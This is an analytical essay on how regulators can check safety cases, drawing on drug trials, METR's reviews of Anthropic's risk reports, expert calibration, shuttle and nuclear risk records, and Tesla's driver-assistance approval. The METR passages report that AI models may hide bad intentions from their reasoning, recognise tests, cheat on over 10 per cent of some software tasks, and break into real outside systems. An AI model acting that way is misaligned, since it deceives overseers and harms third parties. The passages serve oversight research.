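Access to the full data mattered in CLASS, a large trial that compared the painkiller celecoxib with two older drugs. An article in a medical journal in 2000 reported fewer ulcer problems with celecoxib over six months. But the trial had run longer, and the FDA's reviewers had all the data, which showed that the advantage largely disappeared over the full period. Even an expert reader could not have worked this out from the article's figures, because they left out the later months.

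Re-analysis is much less likely to catch invented records that look plausible. In a safety study of the antibiotic telithromycin, a doctor in Alabama enrolled more than 400 patients and fabricated data. FDA inspectors found the problems by visiting the clinic and going through its files. The agency needs both re-analysis and inspections, and it can insist on them because a company that refuses will not get its drug approved. A regulator of learned systems could make access to raw records a condition of applying for credit.

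### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers of AI models have mostly depended on the developer's consent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review several of its risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe.

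For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. They also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions their assessment would depend on. To test the company's answers, they wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers. They completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

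One checklist item concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If training penalises bad intentions in that text, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the report would have had little chance of finding this.

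METR disagreed mainly about hidden misalignment. It thought the model could have bad motives without ever writing them down, and might recognise tests without showing it. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training.

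In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff saw five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted the alignment tests, however, because the model might have recognised them. METR also had its own evidence that the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long software tasks.

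METR also objected that Anthropic had shown little about the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers after the company followed up with them. It worried that they might have felt pressure to change them.

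By May, METR had seen the survey questions and more details of the follow-up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects the count. One of the five had never directly answered no, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The form's lowest option was a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 49 per cent also counted as a no. METR's March review had repeated the miscount because the reviewers had not seen the data, and even a careful reading of Anthropic's summary could not reveal the error.

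METR found in May that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR had also said in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. A regulator that must decide before release has no evidence from public use. If it has other evidence from outside the application, it can reasonably use it, but it should record that the applicant's own case fell short. Otherwise the next applicant may treat a weak case as an accepted standard.

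Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not, and the only change METR made for confidentiality was to reword one minor point in the March review. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had not appeared. The arrangement shows why a regulator should ask about money and organisation separately. METR (2026) disclosed in September that it had evaluated another model, Claude Opus 5.5, under an unpaid agreement, but that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary.

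SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a substitute for a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, several of which went against Anthropic.

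### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

A regulator can address applicants' objection that independent checks cost too much by starting with a small random audit and paying for more expensive checks only if the audit finds problems or the applicant wants a large credit. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case cost little compared with developing a frontier model, but the reviewers mainly checked documents. Re-analysing raw data or building a rival analysis would take longer.

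Preparing data for a reviewer can expose flaws in how the data was collected, even before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While assembling transcripts that METR had requested, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

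Trade secrecy is a reason to control access to evidence, but not to withhold it from the review body. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Earlier access was sometimes much more limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

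The deeper access soon led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public could see little of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this redaction, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A regulator whose own staff had the same access could examine the evidence itself.

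Confidentiality makes errors harder to catch, even when the regulator has all the data. NHTSA had Tesla's mileage data all along, but the flaw in the agency's Autosteer figure became known only after outsiders obtained the data. If the full data must stay secret, the regulator could publish a summary table or let a second group of analysts examine the data under a confidentiality agreement.

Scarce expertise is harder to remedy, because many of the people who understand a new system work for its developer or would like to. One response is to share assessors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single team assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A shared assessor learns what a normal answer looks like across several companies, which helps make up for the regulator's lack of precedent. But if that assessor has a blind spot,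 it will miss the same kind of flaw at every company.

Copies of one language model used as reviewers have the same weakness. In its March review, METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for important checks, and ideally to have people verify their judgements. A regulator that shares a human assessor with others could send a random sample of finished reviews to a second team, which would start from the raw data without seeing the first team's conclusions.

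## How far stated probabilities can be trusted

After every check, parts of a safety case still rest on somebody's judgement. The helicopter company's chief engineer might be 95 per cent sure that the camera will miss no more than 2 per cent of aircraft over snow, where nobody has flown it. Before relying on that confidence, a reviewer needs to know how often this engineer is right when 95 per cent sure.

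### Calibration, precision and accuracy

A person is calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. If a calibrated engineer gives ranges for many unknown quantities and is 90 per cent sure of each range, about 90 per cent of the ranges should contain the true value.

Precision here means how narrow the ranges are. An engineer who predicts that pilots will take between 0 and 60 seconds to react to a warning will almost certainly be right, but the reviewer learns nothing from it.

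The accuracy of a single estimate is weak evidence about calibration. A forecaster who gives fog a 10 per cent chance and then sees fog has not made a mistake, because fog should follow one in ten such forecasts. Poor calibration shows up only over many forecasts. If seven out of ten true values fall outside an engineer's 90 per cent ranges, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, since a calibrated engineer would do that badly about once in 110,000 sets of ten.

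### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for scoring experts and combining their judgements. Analysts have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

1. The analyst picks about ten or more "seed" questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
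2. For each seed question, and for each question of real interest, every expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of lying below the first, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the second and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the third.
3. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest.
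4. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those shares by chance.
5. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
6. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.

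The calibration score comes from a standard statistical test, which Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out. For *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ),

where *sₖ* is the share of true answers in each range and *pₖ* is the share that should be there. The score is the chance of a value at least as large as *T* under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

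Suppose the true answers to ten questions split 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one expert's four ranges, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across another's. The first expert has a *T* of about 0.9 and a score of 0.83. The second, whose 90 per cent ranges missed the true answer six times out of ten, has a *T* of about 15 and a score of 0.002. Even if the second expert has twice the information score, the first gets more than 99 per cent of the weight.

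The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the end points of their ranges is a common mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely.

### Validation and its critics

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. On the seed questions, about three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a statistical test rejected their calibration at the 5 per cent level, so knowing a field well evidently does not make someone good at stating how sure they are.

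One way to test whether the differences between experts are just luck is to shuffle the answers at random among the members of each panel. When this was done 1,000 times for each of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of them. Luck alone would produce that result in two or three.

Researchers disagree more about whether weighting experts by their scores improves the combined forecast. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early validation tested the weighted forecasts on the same questions, and with the same formula, used to set the weights. In later work, Cooke and his co-authors set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting beat a simple average in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower,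 although they were slightly less well calibrated than the simple average.

Other researchers left out one question at a time and got weaker results. The largest of these analyses, on 40 older studies, found no significant difference between weighting the experts and treating them equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that this test is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question moves weight towards the experts who got it wrong. They demonstrate the bias with a simple example. But Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both defences of it. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, also object that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

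Calleo found a different weakness in the test, which treats the seed questions as independent even though analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise can then push many answers outside an expert's ranges at once and give a calibrated expert a low score. In three studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Across 45 published studies, 75 per cent of experts scored below 5 per cent. If the questions carried half the information they seemed to, that share would still be 53 per cent.

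A regulator with one applicant has few experts to weight, so it can mostly set aside the dispute about weights and use the scores to decide how far to trust the applicant's own ranges. But the seed questions test claims at the 5 and 95 per cent levels. A good score on them doesn't show whether an engineer's one-in-a-million claims are reliable, and nobody could score those without millions of similar claims.

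### The chance that the argument is wrong

For very small probabilities, the main worry is that the argument behind the number contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk if the calculation's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the accident and *A* for a sound argument, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

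Suppose the helicopter company argues that its software has a one in a million chance of causing a fatal accident in a year. A reviewer thinks the argument has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 51 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the company refined its calculation until it gave one in a billion, the overall risk would only fall to 50 in a million.

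An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in its model of the particular system or in its arithmetic. Ord and his co-authors cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. They also describe a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The accelerator was apparently safe even though the original argument was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument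 fails.

An applicant can object that the 5 per cent and the one in a thousand are both guesses. That is true, and different guesses change the result a lot. The table gives the overall risk per million when the applicant claims one in a million.

| Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
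| 5% | 6 | 51 | 501 |
| 20% | 21 | 201 | 2,001 |

The results differ by a factor of a thousand, so a regulator should not treat 51 in a million as a measurement. But they are all higher than the claimed risk, and a reviewer who leaves the term out is also guessing, because that assumes the argument cannot be wrong. If the risk is one in a thousand when the argument fails, the reviewer would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of the argument for the overall risk to stay below two in a million. The regulator can ask the applicant to justify that confidence. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of being right here, the estimate would still be about 6 in a million.

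The objection also loses force when the regulator can replace a guess with a record of how similar estimates turned out.

### Shuttle estimates and the flight record

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

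NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. At the managers' estimated rate of 1 loss in 100,000 flights, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, it was 39 per cent. The managers' figure varies between sources. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who said the estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in 11,000.

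The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. A regulator therefore cannot simply prefer engineers' estimates to managers'.

A better guide at the time was a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little below 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They gave no evidence that having a crew made the rockets safer.

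Using a model that drew on knowledge gained from both accidents, NASA analysts later estimated that the risk on the first flight had been about 1 in 12. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared such hindsight estimates with what the same model would have predicted without that knowledge. They estimated that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The hindsight figures also come from a model, but they suggest that even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights.

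The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident showed only that the risk per flight was probably below about 1 in 8, by the bound for zero events. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell significantly only after the accidents exposed them.

### Nuclear estimates and the dispute over counting

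In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and his co-authors count three such accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, there would have been a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents, so this record is much weaker evidence against the estimate than the shuttle's flight record is against its managers' estimate.

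The result also depends on what counts as an event. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Five in 10,000 would be ten times the estimate. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so counting them separately overstates the independent evidence. A defender of the study can also point out that it covered American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was in the United States.

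Benjamin and his co-authors offer another partial defence. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor control-room instruments, which the study had not considered, and Chernobyl to a kind of operator error that risk analyses did not then cover. If only Fukushima counts, the rate is one in 15,000, close to the prediction. The study may therefore have been about right for the causes it included. But a regulator needs the total risk of a meltdown, including from causes that an analysis leaves out.

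*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies of past accidents find that the nuclear industry's analyses greatly underestimate the risk, although the accident data are incomplete. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that this bias is built into the method, which cannot account for links between the events that start an accident and the protections meant to stop it. The 787 battery estimate failed in a similar way, because it left out conditions that mattered in flight.

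### Fixing the analysis in advance

A forecast can be tested fairly only if the forecaster cannot later change what counts as success. Feynman describes such a change in the rules for the shuttle's engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time allowed in service. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, officials decided to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

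Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their trials. Before the results are known, they publicly state the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. Without that commitment, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise the best. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one outcome, it has a 22 per cent chance of appearing so on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

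Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none registered in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered in advance, only 2 did. But 12 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half the later trials might have reported a success, close to the 57 per cent of earlier trials that did.

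This before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations (the share of trials that used a placebo, for example, barely changed), but they state that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be more informative, though researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

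A regulator can require registration without first settling the cause, because registering an analysis takes little effort and removes an obvious way to inflate a benefit. The helicopter company would have to file its comparator, its rules for excluding data and its main calculation in advance, as well as the trial's dates and the events it will count. It could still report other findings if it labelled them as unplanned.

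### Building a record from nothing

A regulator with no earlier cases can build a record of the applicant's accuracy by making the applicant predict quantities that can soon be checked. For the helicopter, these could include how far away the camera detects a glider in haze, how many false alarms it gives per 100 flight hours and how many seconds pilots take to look up. The engineers whose judgement supports the safety case should file their predictions as 90 per cent ranges before the tests. The regulator should choose the quantities, since an applicant could pick easy ones, and should choose quantities that depend on different causes so that one surprise doesn't decide the score.

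The regulator then runs tests whose details the applicant does not know, and checks other predictions in a limited early period of service. Suppose 12 of 20 true values fall inside the team's ranges, where a calibrated team would expect 18. A calibrated team would get 12 or fewer about once in 2,400 tries. If the predictions overlap so much that they carry only half the information, the result is more like 6 out of 10, and a calibrated team would get 6 or fewer about 1.3 per cent of the time. Either way, the team was probably overconfident.

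Later claims from the same team then need wider ranges. Suppose the team's ranges should have held 90 per cent of the true values but held only 60 per cent. If its errors follow a bell curve, those ranges were about half as wide as they should have been. The reviewer can therefore double the width of the team's next range, so that a predicted reduction in collisions of 40 to 60 per cent becomes 30 to 70 per cent. The direction of the misses also matters, because a team whose system keeps doing better than predicted is badly calibrated but gives no reason to doubt its safety claims. A team that gives very wide ranges will pass the calibration test, but its claims will be too vague to earn much credit.

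For rare accidents, which these predictions cannot test, the regulator can borrow the record of similar technologies. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 first or second flights of new or substantially changed rockets from experienced American developers. This record includes the successes, so it avoids the problem of studying only famous disasters. Cross and Vesely combine it with the engineers' own calculation:

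p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ,

where *p₀* is the calculated failure probability, *pₑ* is the early failure rate of similar equipment and *f* is the weight on that early record. A completely new part has an *f* of 1, and a part that has proved itself elsewhere has a lower one. In their example, an upper-stage engine already used on other rockets has an *f* of 0.12, but the software gets no credit because it will be unique to the new rocket. A newly trained network would presumably get none either.

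The formula has the same form as the one for a mistaken argument, with *f* as the chance that the argument is wrong and *pₑ* as the risk if it is. The record of similar equipment therefore supplies *pₑ*, one of the two numbers the applicant objected to as guesses, but choosing *f* still takes judgement.

Benjamin and his co-authors suggest a simpler discount, a margin for risks the analysis has missed. Their main categories, converted into multipliers for the calculated failure rate, are as follows.

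| Type of system | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | 1 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ranked first | 2 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ranked above cost and schedule | 3 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety | 5 |
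| Technology far beyond experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule ranked well above safety | up to 10 |

If the helicopter company calculates one dangerous malfunction per million flight hours, the regulator might plan for three to five. It should use either this multiplier or the rocket formula, because using both would adjust for the same uncertainty twice. The multipliers come mostly from space programmes, some categories are based on a single programme, and nobody has tested them on learned software. The regulator should choose which technology to compare against before it sees the applicant's figure, because an early failure rate from rockets would be far higher than one from cockpit displays.

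The regulator should discount an applicant's stated probabilities less as the applicant's predictions come true and as engineers find and fix faults. Time without an accident is a weaker reason to reduce the discount, since the space shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger was lost on the 25th. If the regulator records every prediction and its result, ten applicants with 20 predictions each will give it 200 scored forecasts to use in judging the eleventh applicant's probabilities.

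## The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

In Europe, a driver assistance system needs approval before drivers can use it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla has published a long dossier of its evidence, so outsiders can test much of the safety argument against the six premises.

### From application to committee vote

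Tesla approached RDW in late 2024, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. A year later, Tesla published a call to action on X that mentioned RDW. RDW (2025) replied that it expected Tesla to show in February 2026 that the system met the required standards, but that this might be delayed. It approved the system on 10 April 2026, for the Netherlands only.

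The system conflicts with parts of UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that control steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Tesla requests five exemptions in its *Article 39* dossier. Two would let the system start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, one on motorways and the other on all other roads, provided a camera can watch the driver. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre even when the driver seems inattentive, corner harder than the regulation allows, and exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

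Lithuania was the first other member state to recognise the provisional approval, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that has opposed quick recognition. Belgium and Denmark followed in June. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, the most populous being Italy, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

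Some regulators had doubts about speeding. In June, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explained that drivers could set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50 per cent, which permits 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Tesla argued that drivers needed the margin when the system misread a limit, but Traficom noted that it also allowed deliberate speeding. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10 per cent. The change probably makes the system safer, but RDW had accepted a setting in April that Tesla gave up seven months later.

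EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving and that the committee may vote at its next meeting, on 15 December. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister has backed fast approval, and Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour. But according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety-related changes.

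A reviewer should not treat a dozen recognitions of the approval as independent checks, because Traficom examined the approval documents together with Tesla and RDW, and other authorities presumably relied on the same documents.

### The marketing figures

In November 2024, Tesla wrote to RDW, linking to its public safety report and claiming that "increased usage" of the system "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent slides to Swedish regulators. According to the slides, Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Reuters obtained the correspondence through public records requests. Independent traffic safety researchers have called the statistics misleading.

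Tesla had compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with an American crash rate that includes much milder crashes. It had also compared its fairly new cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. The figure of 32,000 lives assumes that Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

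RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed the American figures. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" to explain his country's plan to approve the system, and the ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla's safety report. Tesla's marketing may therefore have influenced the Greek plan even if RDW ignored it.

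The marketing is a reason to check Tesla's other numbers carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. Driving seven times as far between crashes would mean 86 per cent fewer crashes per mile. The dossier uses better comparisons and supports a much smaller benefit.

### Crash rates in North America

The dossier's main crash study (Study 5) covers January to October 2025. It compares North American Teslas using the system with manually driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and other active safety features. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint, and minor if it sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The table also includes the reduction in emergency braking from Study 2, and its last column compares the same North American crashes with those of manually driven Teslas in Europe.

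| Road class | Fewer emergency braking events | Fewer minor collisions | Fewer major collisions | Fewer major collisions than European manual drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 73% | 52% | 45% | 0% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 80% | 59% | 69% | 43% |
| Urban collector | 81% | 52% | 50% | 16% |
| Local access | 84% | 48% | 40% | 4% |

Tesla also compares the system with its own early cars that lack active safety features, and reports a 71 to 90 per cent reduction in major collisions. This comparison is of little use to a European regulator, because EU law already requires crash-avoidance technology in new cars.

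Separating the road classes shrinks the apparent reduction in collisions. Cars using the system had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, 61 per cent fewer per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But 63 per cent of the system's miles were on motorways, compared with 46 per cent of manual miles. At the manual rate for each road class, the system's miles would have produced about 752 major collisions, so the reduction is 49 per cent.

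The benefit shrinks much further when the comparison is with European drivers. At their rates, the same mix of roads would have produced about 435 major collisions, so the reduction is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 21 per cent. On motorways, the ratio of the two rates is 1.002, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

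Neither 49 nor 12 per cent is an estimate of the benefit in Europe. On most types of road, European Tesla drivers have about 40 to 45 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than North American ones. If European roads make the system safer to the same degree, it could keep most of its 49 per cent advantage. But it could be worse than a European driver if its remaining crashes come from its own mistakes, because unfamiliar signs and large numbers of cyclists could cause more of them. The dossier has no customer crash data from Europe with which to test these possibilities.

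In its explanation of the April approval, RDW stressed that the American software differs from the European version and "is NOT comparable" to it. The dossier's only large body of crash data comes from the American software, which makes applying those data to the European version harder to defend.

### What road class leaves out

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It warns that drivers may choose when to use the system, and that the results are "observational associations", not causal estimates. This is much more careful than anything in the marketing, but the dossier's overview still concludes that the evidence demonstrates equivalent or superior safety.

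To produce the whole 49 per cent reduction, these factors would have to make manual driving about twice as dangerous as driving with the system on the same class of road, which would take strong selection. The 12 per cent reduction compared with European drivers would require a difference of only 14 per cent, about the same as in the earlier invented wet-weather example.

The cars also differ, because the system's figures come only from cars with Tesla's latest hardware, while the manual group in Study 5 is not limited to that hardware. A separate study of lane changes limits its manual group to cars with the same hardware whose owners had enabled the system. Tesla could repeat the crash comparison with that group to remove some of the differences between cars and owners.

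### The five-second rule and the missing cyclists

Tesla attributes a collision to the system if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. A crash therefore does not count as manual driving just because the software handed over control a second earlier. The rule also attributes to the system some crashes that the driver caused after taking over, which makes it cautious in that respect.

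A five-second window may still be too short when a driver takes over a badly placed car and spends longer than that trying to recover. Tesla could check whether this matters by repeating the count with windows of 10 and 30 seconds. It would take about 370 additional major collisions to erase the benefit over North American manual driving, which seems very unlikely, but only about 53 to erase the 12 per cent benefit over European drivers.

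The definition of a collision has a more serious gap. If a car weighing 2,000 kg hits a pedestrian weighing 80 kg at 50 km/h, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only about 2 km/h:

50 × 80 ÷ (2,000 + 80) ≈ 1.9.

That is far below the threshold of 8 km/h, so the impact would count as neither a major nor a minor collision unless it set off an airbag or another restraint. The rule applies to both groups, so it need not bias the comparison of car-to-car crashes, but it is a large omission for Dutch cities because the rates could look excellent whatever the system did to pedestrians and cyclists.

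### Zero collisions in Europe

Tesla's European evidence comes from its engineering fleet. The overview reports more than 793,000 miles in eight countries with no major or minor collision "due to" the system's performance. By the bound for zero events, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision per 265,000 miles.

The dossier's own European figures show that the fleet's 793,000 miles without a major or minor collision are weak evidence of safety. On the same mix of roads, ordinary European owners driving manually would have about one such collision per million miles, which gives them a 44 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. The upper bound on the fleet's collision rate is about 3.6 times the manual rate, so the fleet's record cannot rule out that the system crashes three times as often as those owners do.

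The dossier's mileage totals differ. One study gives about 756,000 miles for 2025, the overview gives 793,000, and the detailed study of the engineering fleet gives 994,000. Different cut-off dates may explain this, but Tesla does not reconcile the totals. With 994,000 miles, the bound improves only to one collision per 331,000 miles. A table headed "Conservative Upper Bounds" lists the miles driven and zero collisions but does not state a bound.

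It is also unclear which collisions Tesla counted. The table gives zero collisions observed, but the text repeatedly refers to zero collisions due to the system. If an engineering driver's car had braked needlessly and been hit from behind, someone would have had to decide whether the collision was due to the system. A reviewer would want a list of all impacts, compiled before anyone assigned a cause.

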